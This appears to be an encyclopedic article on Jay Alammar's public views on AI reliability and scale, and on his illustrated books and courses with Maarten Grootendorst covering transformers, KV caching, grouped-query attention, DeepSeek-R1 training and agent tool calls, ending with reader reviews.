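### His public views and later evidence

In 2023 Alammar's main message was that demos mislead. People post the one good result out of 20 attempts, he told What's AI, but a product "cannot work just three out of 10 times" and needs to work nine times out of ten. In a talk that year, transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Cohere's Alammar encourages effective strategy for Generative AI* (2023), he said generative AI was impressive but "not yet reliably impressive". He pointed out that the programming site Stack Overflow had banned answers written by GPT models because they looked good but were too often wrong.

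This was probably still a fair description of agents in early 2025, when Command A and GPT-4o both scored only a little above 50% on Taubench. Newer models have since scored much higher. Agents are especially hard to make reliable because errors accumulate. If a task has five steps and each works nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the whole task works only 59% of the time. Alammar was enthusiastic about agents by the end of 2024, when he compared the moment to the invention of the personal computer, but he also said their reliability needed a lot more work.

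His view of programming became outdated sooner. In the Snorkel AI talk, he recalled a demo in which GPT-3 wrote the code for a website from a description, and said that "we still don't really have this technology yet". Two years later, Command A scored 86.2% on short programming problems. By then he had changed his mind and told Data Science Dojo that models could sometimes write very complicated software from plain-language instructions.

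Alammar has also argued for years that models don't have to keep getting bigger. He made the case in *The Illustrated Retrieval Transformer*, his post on DeepMind's RETRO, which was published by 8 January 2022, when a Korean translation appeared. Completing "The Dune film was released in" requires a fact, while completing other sentences requires only familiarity with the language. Storing facts in the model's parameters is inefficient, so RETRO looks them up. It splits the input into chunks, makes an embedding of each and finds the two closest passages in a database of 2 trillion tokens. Some of its layers then use attention to draw on those passages.

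He wrote that RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, performed on par with GPT-3, with 185 billion. GPT-3 actually has 175 billion, but this barely changes the ratio. More importantly, DeepMind's paper, *Improving Language Models by Retrieving from Trillions of Tokens*, reports in its abstract comparable performance on the Pile, a large collection of text used to test how well models predict the next token. Similar results on that test don't make the two models equal at everything.

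Cohere reported that its small model, Command R7B, scored 26.3% on GPQA, a test of hard science questions on which guessing among the four options would give 25%. The larger Command A scored nearly twice as much. A database can supply facts that a small model lacks, but these questions also take reasoning. Alammar's later position is consistent with this. At the end of 2024 he said that scale had taken models to "a good place", and that he expected more of the future progress to come from better data and from letting models do more computation before they answer. Small models also suit Cohere's customers, who often want to run them on their own machines.

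In mid-2023, Alammar predicted that many five-person companies would reach valuations of a billion dollars "pretty soon" with the help of AI. He gave no date, which makes the prediction hard to test. A valuation also reflects what investors expect, so a few such companies wouldn't prove that five people can do the work of hundreds. He was more careful about jobs when Data Science Dojo asked which professions would disappear. He preferred to think of a job as a collection of tasks, some of which software will take over sooner than others, and said the pace was hard to predict.

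He has also been cautious about the largest claims for AI. In his talk on RAG, given before his first book came out in autumn 2024, he put the chance that AI would matter as much as writing or the printing press at less than 40%, up from less than 20% two years earlier. He doesn't speculate about when AI will match human intelligence in general. He thinks people should pay more attention to recommender systems, which already determine what billions of people read and watch.

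He worries mostly about misuse and misplaced trust. In 2023 he said only that there were opportunities for misuse and that people should be cautious. At the end of 2024 he gave examples: scam calls that imitate a relative's voice, people who believe a chatbot because it is fluent, and people who form deep relationships with one. He compared these to email spam, which people learned to recognise over time. He calls himself a tech optimist, but said good outcomes would depend partly on "good regulation", without naming any rule he would support.

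He doesn't appear to have taken a public position on whether advanced AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. When he talked about aligning models in 2023, he meant training them to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. He came closest to addressing the larger question when he told Data Science Dojo that films such as *The Terminator* are useful as warnings because they can help prevent the futures they show.

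## Books and courses since 2024

Since 2024 Alammar has written most of his longer explanations with Maarten Grootendorst, the creator of BERTopic, whom he interviewed for Cohere in 2022. They have published three books and a video course together. Grootendorst has master's degrees in organisational psychology, clinical psychology and data science. He was a data scientist at the Netherlands Comprehensive Cancer Organization when they wrote the first book, and O'Reilly, their main publisher, now lists him as a developer relations engineer at Google DeepMind.

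Alammar and Grootendorst already explained models with pictures. In his newsletter post *Hands-On Large Language Models*, Grootendorst cited *The Illustrated Transformer* and his own visual guide to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, as examples of their shared style. He wrote that they cared more about understanding a technique than about writing down its equations.

### The first book

*Hands-On Large Language Models* came out in September 2024, with 428 pages and almost 300 illustrations. Alammar and Grootendorst (2024) wrote it for beginner to intermediate readers. The code is free online. The first of the book's three parts explains how language models work, the second covers using existing models, and the third covers training and fine-tuning them.

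Judging by its table of contents, O'Reilly's *Hands-On Large Language Models* seems to draw on each man's earlier work. Chapter 3 grew out of Alammar's transformer post, and chapter 8 covers semantic search, reranking and RAG, which he had been teaching at Cohere. Chapter 5 uses BERTopic to find topics in research papers on language technology and adds a text-generation step to it, much as Alammar's library Topically used a language model to name groups of texts.

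The book often shows several ways to solve the same problem. In chapter 4, the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The reader can use a model already trained for this task, a simple classifier that takes embeddings as input, or a ChatGPT prompt. The chapter also covers classification without labelled reviews, for example by comparing each review's embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a negative review" and "a positive review" and choosing the closer phrase.

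### How the transformer explanation changed

Alammar added a note to *The Illustrated Transformer* to tell readers that chapter 3 is an updated and expanded version. The chapter replaces the original's opening translation system with a model that writes, one token at a time, an email apologising to Sarah for a "tragic gardening mishap". It also includes his "Shawshank Redemption" example for the feed-forward network.

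Much of the new material is about speed and memory. To process a new token, the model needs that token's query and the keys and values of all the tokens before it. In a text generator, each token depends only on earlier ones, so the old keys and values don't change as the text grows, and the program can store them in a "KV cache" instead of recalculating them. According to *Looking Inside Large Language Models*, a reader's notes on the chapter, the book's demonstration took 4.5 seconds to generate 100 tokens with the cache and 21.8 seconds without it.

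But the cache takes up memory. In the 2018 post, each of the eight attention heads has its own keys and values. The chapter adds grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set. Each head still has its own queries, so the heads can give different weights to the same words.

Sebastian Raschka, in *Grouped-Query Attention*, works out the saving for Qwen3 8B, a model with 36 layers. Each layer has 32 attention heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. A key or a value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. For one token, a layer therefore stores

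2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. Over 36 layers this comes to about 147,000 bytes per token. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the same formula gives:

| Method | Sets of keys and values per layer | Size of the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention (as in 2018) | 32 | 5.9 GB |
| Grouped-query attention | 8 | 1.5 GB |
| Multi-query attention | 1 | 0.2 GB |

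Multi-query attention saves the most memory, but it can make the model's output worse. Grouped-query attention is a compromise.

The chapter also replaces the old positional encoding, which the model added to each embedding at the start. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key inside the attention layers by an angle that depends on the token's position. If the angle grows by 10 degrees per position, a query at position 5 turns by 50 degrees and a key at position 3 by 30, a difference of 20. At positions 105 and 103, the difference is also 20. The rotation affects the dot product only through this difference, so the score reflects how far apart the two words are, wherever they occur in the text. Real models use many different angles at once.

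In 2025 the two men turned this material into a free video course for DeepLearning.AI, *How Transformer LLMs Work*. It lasts 1 hour 44 minutes and has 13 video lessons, two of which include code. DeepLearning.AI describes it as a beginner's course. It begins with the bag-of-words method, which represents a text by counting its words and ignores their order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" look the same. The next lessons introduce embeddings, attention and the transformer as improvements on this method.

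The course also has a nine-minute lesson on mixture of experts, a topic without its own section in the book. In an ordinary transformer layer, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many of these networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters with little more calculation per token, but the computer must still keep all the experts in memory.

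### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 Alammar explained in his newsletter, Language Models & Co., how the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek had released R1 the same month, letting anyone download its weights and describing how it had trained the model.

*The Illustrated DeepSeek-R1* opens with a figure from chapter 12 of the book that shows the usual three steps of training. A model first learns to predict text, then learns from examples of good answers, and finally adjusts to people's preferences. Alammar uses this figure to show where DeepSeek did something different:

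1. DeepSeek started from a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.
2. In an experiment called R1-Zero, it trained this model on reasoning problems by reinforcement learning alone, without example answers. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages.
3. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, some of them from R1-Zero, and applied reinforcement learning again. This produced an interim model that was good at reasoning and worse at other tasks.
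4. The interim model wrote the reasoning examples for R1, 600,000 in all. People could have written 5,000, but 600,000 would have been very expensive.
5. DeepSeek trained R1 on these examples, then used reinforcement learning to improve it on both reasoning and general tasks.

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and Alammar explains this with a small programming task. The model has to write Python code that sorts a list of numbers and puts 42 at the start, so the input 3, 1, 2 should give 42, 1, 2, 3. He draws four attempts: one that isn't code, one in the wrong language, one in Python that fails the tests, and one that is correct. A program can check each attempt without a human judge. He also suggests measuring how fast the code runs, so that training can favour efficient solutions. These are examples of what a developer could check, and he doesn't present them as DeepSeek's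 own list.

*DeepSeek R1 for Beginners*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reuses one of Alammar's pictures and explains how the scores change the model. DeepSeek's method compares each answer's score with the average for its group. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer is 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it, so training makes answers like the correct one more likely and the others less likely.

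Alammar and Grootendorst later wrote a book on DeepSeek for Chinese readers with the publisher Turing Education. According to Grootendorst's *Books*, it has almost 120 colour illustrations of mixture of experts, reasoning models and attention. The subject suits an illustrated book because DeepSeek's R1 model combines all three. R1 uses mixture of experts in all but the first three of its 61 layers.

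The newsletter, *Language Models & Co*, appears rarely. Its entry in the Reletter directory describes it as monthly but showed only five issues by May 2026. Alammar also covered the newer subjects in a talk at PyData London in 2025. The abstract lists reasoning models, the sequences of steps that agents take, and reward models, which score a model's answers.

### The book on agents

O'Reilly published *An Illustrated Guide to AI Agents* in September 2026, two years after the first book, which covered agents only in the last part of a chapter on text generation. The new book has 450 pages and more than 300 illustrations. Grootendorst and Alammar wrote it for professionals, students and other curious readers, but O'Reilly rates it intermediate to advanced, a level above the first book. A provisional contents list from December 2025 had chapters on memory, tools, planning, evaluation, coding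 agents and groups of agents that work together.

In the introduction, Grootendorst and Alammar write that agents can decide "which actions to take, when to take them, and even how". Tools make those actions possible. A language model can only write text, so another program has to carry out whatever it asks for. DeepLearning.AI's *Agentic Design Patterns Part 3* gives the example of a user who wants to know what $100 will be worth after 12 years at 7% compound interest. A tool call works roughly like this:

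1. The developer puts a description of each tool into the model's input, including what it does and what information it needs.
2. The model reads the question and writes a request in an agreed format. Here it asks a Python tool to calculate 100 × 1.07¹².
3. An ordinary program recognises the request, runs the calculation and gets 225.22.
4. The program adds this number to the model's input.
5. The model writes the answer, $225.22, or asks for another tool if it needs one.

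The model might have got the arithmetic wrong by itself. It also lacks the information to answer some questions, such as what the weather is in Paris today, the example in *Function Calling in AI Agents*. A tool doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the model writes 0.7 instead of 0.07, Python's result will be wrong. But the request goes through an ordinary program, so a developer can check it first and require a person's approval before the agent sends an email or spends money.

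The agents book also covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools without writing a new connection for every pair.

The surrounding program also has to include the relevant history in each call, because the model doesn't remember earlier ones. The first book covers three ways to do this. The program can send the whole conversation, which eventually becomes too long; only the last few exchanges, which loses older facts; or a summary, which may leave out a detail that matters later.

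### Reviews, teaching and how fast the books date

Most of the independent evidence concerns the first book, *Hands-On Large Language Models*. On Goodreads, 242 readers had given it an average of about 4.3 stars out of 5, and none had given it fewer than three. Many praised the illustrations and the level of detail, which one reader placed between a blog post and an academic paper.

Four reviewers were unhappy with the treatment of fine-tuning. One thought the last chapter was rushed, and another struggled with the whole final part. The others wanted more code and more realistic examples. There were also serious complaints about the illustrations, which the book relies on heavily. Regis Hattori wrote that some diagrams came without an explanation, as if they were obvious, and Mikhail Filatov found some of them misleading.

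A reader in April 2025 wished the book had covered grouped-query attention and mixture of experts. Chapter 3 does cover grouped-query attention, but mixture of experts is missing. The reader also felt that Alammar's blog explained the inside of a transformer better than the book did.

Teachers have used the book too. A Goodreads reviewer who teaches professional courses at Eindhoven University of Technology put it near the top of his list of standard books for the class. Roger Whitney credited it as a source for *Doc 7 News, Model, Attention* (2025), a lecture in a course on applied language models at San Diego State University. His slides follow chapter 3 through token-by-token generation, caching and grouped-query attention, but use other material, with worked numbers and equations, for the detailed calculation of attention. This fits the authors' decision to put intuition first, but it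 also means that students who need the mathematics need a second book.

Grootendorst calls the first book one of O'Reilly's best-selling titles but gives no sales figures. SourcePulse's *Hands-On-Large-Language-Models* listed 15,741 stars for the book's code on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again. This shows a lot of interest, but not how many people worked through the examples.

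Reviewers disagreed about how long the book would stay current. In October 2024 Emre Sevinç expected parts of it to be outdated in "at most a few years", and said that a new embedding method had appeared before he finished reading. Another reader thought in May 2025 that it had aged very well. Some parts have aged faster than others. Chapter 6 teaches readers to prompt a model to reason step by step, but four months after publication DeepSeek released a model trained to do this without such a prompt. The main example model in chapter 3, Phi-3-mini, can process only about 4,000 tokens at a time. But the explanations of embeddings and attention still apply, and grouped-query attention was a good choice for the update. Raschka describes it as the default in a large share of modern language models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

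Alammar and Grootendorst fill some of the gaps with free guides. The book's code page lists several, including ones on mixture of experts, reasoning models and DeepSeek-R1. The agents book is too new to have a similar record of reviews, and in September 2026 the Polish bookseller Helion had no reader ratings for it. Its chapters on particular tools will probably go out of date sooner than its explanation of how a tool call works.
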